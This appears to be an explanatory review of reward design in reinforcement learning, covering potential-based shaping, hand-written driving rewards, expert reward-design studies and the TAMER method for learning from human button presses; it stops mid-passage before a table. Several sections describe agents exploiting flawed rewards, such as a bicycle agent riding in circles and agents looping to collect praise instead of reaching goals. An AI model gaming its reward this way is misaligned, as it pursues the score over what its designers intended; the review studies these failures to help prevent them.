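# Human reward-shaping and automatic reward design: how they compare and where they have been tested

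## Rewards, shaping and the sources of a training signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a numerical score, called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. What it learns therefore depends heavily on how the rewards are produced. Traditionally, an engineer writes a rule that computes them. A person can also supply them live by watching the program and pressing one button for approval and another for disapproval. Some researchers fit a statistical model to people's judgements and use it to compute rewards. In automatic reward design, another program, today usually a language model, writes the scoring rule.

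### A small maze

One example is a five-by-five grid in which only the sixteen squares around the edge are open. The learner starts in the bottom-left corner, and the exit is in the top-right. One corridor runs along the bottom and up the right side, and reaches the exit in eight moves. The other runs up the left side and along the top, but after seven moves it ends at a wall with the exit just behind it.

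The learner is called the agent. Its state is its situation, here the square it occupies, and its actions are the four moves up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The reward function assigns a number to every step. The states, actions, reward function, transition rule (which state follows from which action) and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal model in reinforcement learning.

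The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ shrinks each later reward a little more. Suppose the maze gives a reward of 1 for entering the exit and 0 for every other step, with γ at 0.9. The direct route has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An agent that walks to the dead end before turning back needs 22 moves, and its return is about 0.11. Discounting therefore favours short routes, although the reward function has no term for time. Another common choice is to penalise time directly. In the simplest grid task that *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes, the agent receives −1 for each time step and 1 for reaching the goal.

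A reward given only at the exit is sparse. An agent that picks among the four moves at random needs 368 moves on average to reach the exit for the first time, and every reward it receives until then is zero. A dense reward gives the agent information at nearly every step. The usual way to make the reward dense, which Yu and colleagues also describe, is to replace the goal reward with minus the distance to the goal. If distance in the maze is the number of squares across and up to the exit, ignoring walls, the agent gets graded information from its first move.

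The distance reward also creates a trap. The two corridors give the same rewards for seven moves. An agent in the dead end is one square from the exit by the distance rule, so pushing against the wall forever gives a reward of −1 per step and a return of −10. Walking back round to the exit takes many steps at larger distances, for a return of about −35. The best policy from that square is therefore to stay put under the distance reward, but to leave under the sparse reward, where leaving gives a return of about 0.23 and staying gives 0.

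### Two meanings of "shaping"

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* defines it as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response, and traces the term to "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In 1943 Skinner set out to train pigeons to guide missiles. According to *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theory*, he gave food for behaviour that came near the goal, then gradually made the requirement more specific. A trainer shaping the maze agent this way would at first reward any step to the right, later only reaching the bottom-right corner, and finally only reaching the exit.

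In machine learning, "shaping" usually means adding a second term F to the task's existing reward function r, so that the agent trains on r + F. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents this as a way to build in prior knowledge about which states are good when the original reward is sparse. Unlike in Skinner's shaping, the requirement for reward does not tighten as the agent improves. Early work on reward shaping was closer to Skinner's method. According to *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it took its ideas from experimental psychology and resembled what researchers now study as curriculum learning, in which the agent practises on a planned sequence of tasks.

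In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone took the word "shaping" from the animal-learning literature. They noted in a footnote that reinforcement learning researchers more often restrict the word to methods that merge the shaping signal and the environment's reward into one. The agents in their paper learned from the trainer's signals alone. They defined shaping as training an agent interactively through positive and negative signals, which is broader than Skinner's definition because it doesn't require the trainer's standard to rise. They expected the standard to rise, because a trainer who sees improvement will probably demand more for the same approval, but they had not tested this. "Interactive shaping" is the clearer name for what they did, and "reward shaping" for adding a term to an existing reward function.

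The term "reward shaping" is still used loosely. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several agents at once, applies it to both adding to a reward and replacing it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi use it for both the added term and the designer's whole cycle of testing and revising a reward function. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts it to cases where the agent trains on the sum of the original reward and an added term but is still evaluated on the original reward alone. If a learned reward model or a generated reward program takes the place of the original reward, the paper classifies this as reward replacement.

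The stricter usage is worth keeping, because the best-known guarantee in the field covers addition only. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a certain kind of added reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Give every state s a fixed number Φ(s), its potential, and let the extra reward for a step from s to s′ be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole discounted run, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the potential in the maze is minus the distance to the exit, every run from the start gains exactly 8, whichever route it takes, and the ranking of routes doesn't change. In the dead end, with this term added, staying earns 1 and leaving earns about 1.23. Using distance to replace the reward trapped the agent, but adding it in this form does no harm. An arbitrary added term isn't guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

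### Four sources of the signal

A live trainer supplies knowledge one judgement at a time while the agent learns. Knox and Stone allowed feedback through buttons, a spoken "yes" or "no", or anything else that converts to a single number. The trainer needs no programming and need not be able to do the task. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter by remote control, or steer a robot with more joints than a handset can control, may still recognise a bad performance. The trainer also need not know why it was bad, which giving advice would require. However, somebody has to watch the agent, and it can be hard to work out which behaviour the feedback refers to, a problem called credit assignment. Human reactions lag, and as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, a button press may concern one state or a whole sequence of them. Knox and Stone judged that a person can label individual steps when they are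 several seconds apart, but not when several occur each second.

An engineer supplies knowledge before learning starts by writing a reward formula. Yu and colleagues report that the formula for a simulated walking figure in Gym-MuJoCo, a standard set of physics tasks, combines a term for survival, a term for forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Once written, the formula can score millions of steps with almost no further effort. In practice the engineer revises it after seeing what the agent has learned, so some of the knowledge is added later. Surveys do not always classify this source in the same way. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), which covers language models, lists predefined rules under automated feedback and gives the accuracy and format rules used to train DeepSeek-R1 as an example, although people wrote those rules and they are coded reward in the ordinary sense.

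To build a reward model, people compare two or more stretches of behaviour and pick the better one, and researchers fit a function to their choices. The function then scores agent behaviour that no judge has seen. People can do the judging before training or in batches during it, so nobody has to keep pace with the agent. Demonstrations can replace comparisons, but many different reward functions explain the same expert behaviour. For example, a recording of someone walking the maze's bottom corridor fits the exit reward, the step penalty and the distance reward equally well. The judge can also be another AI system. *Sailing by the Stars* describes human comparisons as high in quality but expensive and hard to extend to new tasks. It describes automated judgements as scalable but possibly less interpretable, less general and less aligned with what people want.

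The remaining source is a program that searches for a reward function. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Singh and colleagues with the formal problem, which is to find the reward function such that an agent trained on it does best by the designer's own reward function. Sorg and colleagues gave one reason not to train on the designer's function directly. Real agents have limits, for instance in the policies they can represent, and a limited agent may do better by the designer's measure when it trains on a different function. In the maze, for example, an agent allowed only a hundred moves of practice may never find the exit with the sparse reward, but could well find it with the distance potential added.

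Today the program that searches for a reward function is usually a language model that writes reward code and sometimes revises it based on training results. The knowledge in that code comes partly from the human writing on which the model was trained and partly from the person who describes the task and chooses the fitness measure, the score used to decide which candidates to keep. A person therefore still judges what counts as success, but does so once, at the start, instead of giving feedback many times during training or tuning a reward formula by hand.

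### Poor but flawless, rich but flawed

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described coded reward as flawless but poor in information, and human feedback as rich in information but flawed. They illustrated the lack of information in coded reward with chess. A program that receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else learns nothing about its opening until the game is over, and then has to work out which of its moves led to the result.

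A human trainer can predict where an agent's behaviour will lead. When the maze agent takes its first step up the left-hand side, the sparse reward is 0, just as it would be for a step along the bottom, but a trainer who can see the map presses "bad" at once. That press reflects the trainer's comparison of the two corridors, which the agent could learn from the coded reward only after finding the exit by chance and tracing the credit back. Human feedback therefore differs from the coded reward because it already judges long-run consequences. For that reason TAMER, Knox and Stone's system for learning from a live trainer, picks the action with the highest predicted approval now and does not add up approval over the future.

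Human trainers make mistakes, get bored and often settle for mediocre behaviour. This fits Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, in which agents with human trainers improved much faster at first, but many agents with coded reward later overtook them.

Sparse coded rewards carry little information, but dense ones can carry much more. A reward equal to minus the distance to the exit gives the maze agent feedback on every move, although that feedback is wrong about the dead end. A dense reward written by an engineer can therefore be informative and flawed in much the same way as a trainer's button presses. The two differ most when the coded reward only registers success.

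Knox and Stone wrote that coded reward is flawless by definition, but this holds only within the model. In a Markov decision process, the best policy is defined as the one with the highest return, so the model contains no other standard by which the reward function could be wrong. The reward function can still fail to capture what someone wanted. Suppose the maze belongs to a warehouse whose owner minds scratched paint. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, scraping along the walls is optimal even though the owner would object to it.

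*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that the correct reward function for a real task is rarely clear. Different measures rank the same policies differently, and even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it maximises. For driving, the designer must put numbers on progress, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car, and then combine them into one. Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure whether such a combination matches the interests of the people affected. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, proves that reward functions of the usual kind can express many but not all of the tasks one might want an agent to perform.

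Knox and Stone restricted their problem to tasks with a performance metric fixed in advance, because they needed one to make comparisons. Their 2010 test task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The coded reward is −1 per time step, and the score is the total of that reward. A human trainer in such a test is trying to convey a goal that the coded reward already specifies exactly. The test can therefore show which method teaches faster and how good the agent becomes, but not how a trainer would compare with an engineer on a task where the engineer's formula is itself a guess. Those are the tasks for which people most want human feedback. Popular testbeds also tend to have goals that are easy to specify. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that grid worlds are appealing because they have few states, which makes experiments fast, and because users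 need no special knowledge.

To compare the four sources, we need to know which produces better agents and how much human time, engineering effort and computing each requires. We also need to know on which tasks, and with which trainers, this has been shown.

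## Reward functions written by hand

An engineer usually writes a reward function as a weighted sum. Each term measures one thing about the current step, such as distance covered or fuel burned, and its weight sets how much that thing counts. The engineer trains an agent on the sum, watches its behavior, changes a weight or adds a term, and trains again. Researchers compare every other source of reward with functions written this way, so it matters how good these functions usually are.

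### Choosing terms and weights

Even a reward term that seems obvious can rank outcomes badly. To reward a car's progress towards its destination, Knox and colleagues first tried the share of the route covered. By that measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. For their own commutes, they would much prefer the car that sometimes cancels.

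Choosing weights is harder still, because the terms come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to weigh any of these against a passenger's comfort. Knox and colleagues suggested expressing every term in money, though they knew of no driving project that had trained an agent on such a reward. The US Department of Transportation already prices small reductions in the risk of death, using a "value of statistical life" that was $11.6 million in 2020.

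Designers who don't know how much each goal should count try different weights until the agent behaves well. Eight teams that had published papers on driving described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all had worked by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same habit outside driving in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, where 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their most recent reward function this way. The objection in principle is that the reward function defines the problem, so a designer who keeps changing it to help one learning algorithm is changing the problem to suit a solution. Knox and colleagues make an exception for extra reward that the designer keeps separate from the task's own reward and adds only to speed up learning.

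### Added reward that leaves the best policy alone

Extra reward of this kind can make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. Suppose an agent in a corridor starts five steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and the engineer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. Without discounting, an agent that walks to the goal collects 6 in total and stops, while one that paces back and forth collects another 1 every two steps for ever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, endless pacing still returns more, about 5.26 compared with 4.75 for the direct walk.

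Researchers have accidentally written reward functions that encouraged the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes the experiment in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

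The remedy is the potential-based bonus from the maze, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed. If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, a step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away costs 1, so a trip there and back earns nothing. For any path and any γ, the bonuses over n steps add up as follows:

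[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, as they did in the maze. The final state's term also disappears. In an endless run, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a run that ends, it is zero if the designer gives every end state a potential of 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. With γ at 0.9, the agent that paces forever and the agent that walks straight to the goal both gain exactly 5 from shaping, so their totals differ only by the goal's own reward.

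The same sum applies from any state s, whatever the agent does next, so the long-run value of every action in s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action doesn't change. Klassen points out that this drop is the same for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer can assume more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

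The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. Ideally, Φ(s) would be the best return achievable from s, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. A rough estimate can still help. In one of Ng and colleagues' grids, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, and each step gives a reward of −1. They set Φ(s) to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, to allow for slips. The estimate can also come from a person's feedback.

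Wiewiora (2011) proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same learning updates as leaving them out and setting the learner's initial value estimates equal to the potential. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess at those values. This fits the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which Knox and colleagues cite, to reward outcomes and put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or values.

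Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change the best policy, but engineers often use rewards without this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study on a running humanoid robot, most successful robot learning has used simpler bonuses that can change the best policy, and potential-based shaping has mostly been studied in grid worlds and other small systems. The classical guarantee also assumes a potential that stays fixed during training, but Bahrpeyma notes that in current systems the information behind the shaping often changes as the agent learns.

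### Checking published driving rewards

To test published reward functions, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten of them closely, and drew up eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault: unsafe shaping, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, or a loophole that an agent can learn. The other four are warnings about missing terms, overlapping terms, trial-and-error tuning, and an incomplete description of the problem.

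At least 13 of the 19 reward functions included shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage the car from moving over to give a pedestrian room. Eight of the 13 came from the ten papers studied closely. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policies.

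The check on rankings compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to estimate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return. These estimates required only adding up the rewards, without training an agent.

The remaining two failed the check on risk. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash halfway through a trip. Driving and parking then have equal value when the car completes five trips for every crash. If each trip is ten kilometres long, that is one crash every 55 kilometres, and the reward function favours driving over parking for any car that crashes less often. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for each paper and compared it with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged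 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have favoured driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. Road standards shouldn't apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing game, but they do apply to the others.

A designer may keep the collision penalty light on purpose, because an agent that crashes constantly at first could learn from a heavy penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest either starting from a better policy or gradually raising the collision weight to its true value. Raising the weight gradually is still shaping, but it is temporary, so the final reward function is the one the designer intends.

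*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched the driving literature for a comprehensive way to validate reward functions and found only these eight checks. It also described some of them as impractical to do by hand. A person can compare how a reward function scores a crash and a parked car with a few calculations, but can't check every situation on the road for bad behavior that the function encourages.

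### Thirty experts and a four-number reward

Driving is a hard case because nobody knows the correct reward function. Booth and colleagues watched experts work on Hungry Thirsty, a task where the right answer was known. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On every step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

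Thirty people with research experience or advanced courses in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose the numbers in a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The first twelve struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the others worked on a four-by-four one. The score would have served as the reward function, because all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions had a best policy that matched the intended one. When they were in opposite corners, 47% did, and the other 53% failed to specify the task.

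One participant's mistake shows the usual cause, which was judging each condition on its own without considering how rewards add up. This person ranked the four conditions sensibly, with 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. Under these numbers, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps. Walking to the food risks losing 1 on each step spent both hungry and thirsty. Among the experts, 83% reasoned about how good each condition was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

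Booth and colleagues connect this with Knox and Stone's earlier finding that lay trainers teach in the same short-sighted way. Such teaching can work for a live trainer, at least with a system like TAMER, which never sums approval over future steps. But a coded reward is always summed, so an engineer who writes one as a set of immediate judgements is applying a trainer's habits to an algorithm that uses rewards differently.

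The study also looked for overfitting. A reward function is overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings if another reward function does worse with them but better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Booth and colleagues first tested for this by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, ranking the functions by the agents' scores, and repeating the exercise with other settings. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. For 107 reward functions written by the experts, correlations across four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of the 107 produced about 46 well-fed steps per episode with one algorithm and almost none with another.

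Of the 22 experts who tried several reward functions and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) counted as having overfit. This is weaker evidence than the correlations because an expert counted if any reward function they had abandoned beat their final choice by four steps per episode with any one of three standard algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the expert had used. Rankings change so much between algorithms that many people will meet that condition without having tuned anything closely.

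The correlations alone are a problem for anyone who uses a hand-written reward as a baseline. If researchers tuned it with one algorithm and run it with another, a poor result may reflect the mismatch. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and an adjustable one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. They tested only Hungry Thirsty, and other tasks may be less sensitive.

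### Scoring a reward function before training

Trial and error is slow because each trial means training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training. A person looks at pairs of recorded runs and says which run in each pair is better. The designer computes the return of every run under the proposed reward function and counts how often the two rankings agree. The result, the trajectory alignment coefficient, is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

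σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. If a person judges five pairs and the reward function agrees on four and reverses one, the coefficient is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. If the reward function agrees on three, reverses one and gives equal returns to the runs in the fifth, the coefficient is (3 − 1)/√(5 × 4), or about 0.45.

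Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the runs in each pair start from the same state (and, in the formal proof, continue indefinitely). Shaping then shifts both returns by −Φ(s₀), so their order stays the same.

The coefficient treats all disagreements alike. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with the returns used above: 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a driver who crashes on one trip in ten, with an expected return of 4. The reward function ranks five of the six possible pairs as a sensible person would, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. But it ranks the dangerous driver above the parked car, which is the fault that matters most.

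In the first user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, which was also used to judge the practitioners' choices, and a real expert's preferences would be less reliable.

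*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which eleven other practitioners chose weights for the eight reward terms of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, while the other five saw only the returns of the runs in each pair. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. But the groups were tiny, and the second group's mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 suggests that one person's reward function worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

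The coefficient did not save much labour. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without. It also needs enough judgements. In Hungry Thirsty, ranking 12 runs gave nearly the same result as ranking 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) found that in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a simpler form of the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons before it could predict clearly better than chance which trained agent would be preferred.

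### The case for writing rewards by hand

Lunar Lander also provides some support for hand-written rewards. With the task's default reward function, which is itself a weighted sum, the lander landed on the pad every time. With two reward models that Muslimani and colleagues fitted to the 148 comparisons, it did so 70% and 50% of the time. Good weights evidently exist for these eight terms, although several participants did not find them in one sitting.

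Researchers can also inspect a written formula. Because the terms and weights were available, Knox and colleagues could show that seven reward functions gave a higher reward for crashing than for staying parked. An engineer can then correct the weight responsible for such a fault. The formula always gives the same number for the same step, and applying it takes almost no computation. Other researchers can reuse it if the paper describes it fully, which only one of the ten driving papers did.

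GT Sophy, Sony AI's racing agent for Gran Turismo, was trained with a hand-written reward function. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it to compete with the world's best players of the game. Speed is easy to reward, but the agent also had to race fairly against other cars, and the rules of sportsmanship are much less precise than a lap time. Reinforcement learning experts and the game's designers developed the current version's reward function over time. Ma and colleagues, who used the agent as a baseline for automatic reward design, report that training it from scratch takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. They describe the human effort that went into the reward function only as "countless hours".

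## Predicting a trainer's approval: TAMER and Deep TAMER

People who can't write a reward function can still press a button when an agent does something good. The simplest way to use this feedback is to pass it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a coded reward. Early systems did this, but it can fail badly in tasks that end when the trainer is generous with praise. TAMER and its successor Deep TAMER instead learn to predict the trainer's approval, without adding it up over time.

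### Approval as ordinary reward

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a learning program of the same name into LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people meet in virtual rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two people, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, or more weakly with gestures such as a hug or a spank. The algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and, in part, to earlier ones.

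Over five months in 2000, 254 users sent Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user gave feedback 594 times, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose word games 99% of the time.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed this to users getting bored with things they had once enjoyed, and to satisfied users no longer sending signals. They did not think learning had failed, which is what a falling reward would normally mean. The two trainers they examined most closely both sent less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. By contrast, a coded reward continues for as long as the behaviour is right.

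Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found a different mismatch when people trained a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and its reward was the trainer's signal plus a reward coded into the environment. Trainers rewarded what the robot had just done, but they also gave rewards in advance to steer it towards what it should do next. A standard learner credits both kinds of reward to past actions. When Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to accept guidance about its next action, learning improved on several measures.

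### When praise makes the goal unattractive

Suppose an agent is four steps from a goal and the trainer gives it a reward of 0.5 for each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, walking to the goal has a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about 1.85, because the episode and its rewards end there. If the agent can find a loop that also gives 0.5 per step, circling forever has a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.95), or 10, so an agent that maximises return will circle instead of going to the goal.

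A large reward for the last step could make the walk worthwhile, but it would have to exceed 10, which is twenty times what the trainer gives for an ordinary good step. With γ at 1, no finite reward would be large enough. The reward formula for the bicycle that rode in circles around its starting point had the same fault, but an engineer could correct it. A live trainer would have to make sure that no loop earned more praise than blame, probably without knowing that this mattered.

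Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the "positive circuits" problem. It matters in practice because trainers praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 had given more positive reward than negative, and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game had given mostly praise.

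Knox and Stone fitted a model to the feedback of each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used each model as the reward function for a reinforcement learning agent. With γ at 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, using up the 400 steps allowed in each episode without reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 collected more predicted approval per episode with γ at 1 than with γ at 0, even though they did worse at the task.

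Those 19 people had taught agents that ignored future reward, and they might have taught differently if they had seen their praise backfire. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to cross a 30-square grid, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 during teaching. Success fell as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, but the difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). Some trainers did adapt. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers gave feedback that left at least one loop with more reward than punishment.

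Heavier discounting weakens the trap. Researchers using coded rewards rarely set γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7 and the kitchen robot 0.75. At 0.75, the endless loop in the example is worth only 2, so a final reward slightly above 2 would lead the agent to choose the goal. Knox and Stone found that every earlier project they reviewed had discounted human reward more steeply than is usual for coded reward, though nobody had pointed out the pattern. TAMER sets γ to 0, the lowest possible value.

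### How TAMER learns

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced the system, whose name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Their 2009 paper extended it to tasks too fast for a trainer to judge one action at a time. TAMER treats the trainer's signals as samples of a function H(s, a), the trainer's approval of action a in state s, and builds an estimate of that function, written Ĥ. In its basic form, the program repeats four operations on every time step:

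1. Add up the trainer's key presses since the last step to get a number h.
2. If h is not zero, compare it with the approval that Ĥ predicted for the previous action, and move Ĥ slightly towards h.
3. Read the new state and compute Ĥ(s, a) for every available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

In the published experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of features. For Tetris, the program used 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes, and described a placement by how much it changed each one. Suppose Ĥ predicts 0.2 for a placement and the trainer presses the positive key once, for +1. The error is 0.8, so with a step size of 0.01, each feature's weight moves by 0.008 times the change in that feature.

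Since the trainer already considers the future when approving an action, the agent only has to fit a function to labelled examples, which is ordinary supervised learning and much easier than working out long-run values. The agent also can't fall into the praise trap in the usual way, because it doesn't add up approval over future steps and so can't raise a total by repeating a loop of praised actions. But a trainer who praises a bad action can still teach the agent to repeat it.

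A silent trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone, an ambiguity that also made Cobot's record hard to interpret. Knox and Stone dealt with it by skipping the update when h is zero, so good behaviour keeps its predicted approval after the trainer stops pressing. This choice isn't essential to the method, and in their later grid experiments they updated the model on silent steps as well.

The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted approval rather than trying actions at random. If that action is bad, the trainer punishes it until its predicted approval drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This works only for actions the trainer knows about, because a trainer who has never thought of a clever move has no reason to punish the ordinary one the agent makes instead.

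TAMER is similar enough to existing algorithms that Knox and Stone published steps for converting Sarsa, a standard method that learns the long-run value of actions, into TAMER. The programmer sets γ to 0, replaces the coded reward with h, skips the update when h is 0, always takes the highest-scoring action, removes the mechanism that passes credit to earlier steps, and lowers the step size. Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as reward replacement, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply, and the trainer's approval determines which policy is best.

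TAMER assumes that the trainer's approval, H, depends only on the state and the action. Small, repeated updates still let its estimate, Ĥ, follow a trainer whose standards change slowly. COACH, a later method, instead assumes that approval depends on how well the agent already behaves.

### Crediting a late button press

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could judge each placement before the next. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time a trainer saw a good move and pressed a key.

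Knox and Stone assumed that each press refers to a single step, but that nobody knows which one. They gave each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target. For Mountain Car they assumed that the delay between an event and the press was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a press comes just as a step ends, the shares are as follows:

| Time before the press (seconds) | Part inside the 0.2–0.6 window (seconds) | Credit |
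|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 |

The most recent step gets no credit, because a person can't react in under 0.2 seconds. The program then multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds the results, and treats the sum as one example with the label h. Suppose Ĥ predicts approval of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three steps that share the credit, from latest to earliest. The blended prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.8, or 0.5. A press worth +1 leaves an error of 0.5, and the update corrects the weights in proportion to the blended features.

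Any one press will probably give some credit to the wrong step. Over many presses these errors should partly cancel, because a good action will be in the window more often when the trainer approves than when the trainer doesn't.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five had a background in artificial intelligence and four had none in computer science. All of them practised first, and the instructions included advice on strategy, such as rewarding a missing behaviour heavily once it appeared. On average their agents cleared 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with results that other researchers had published:

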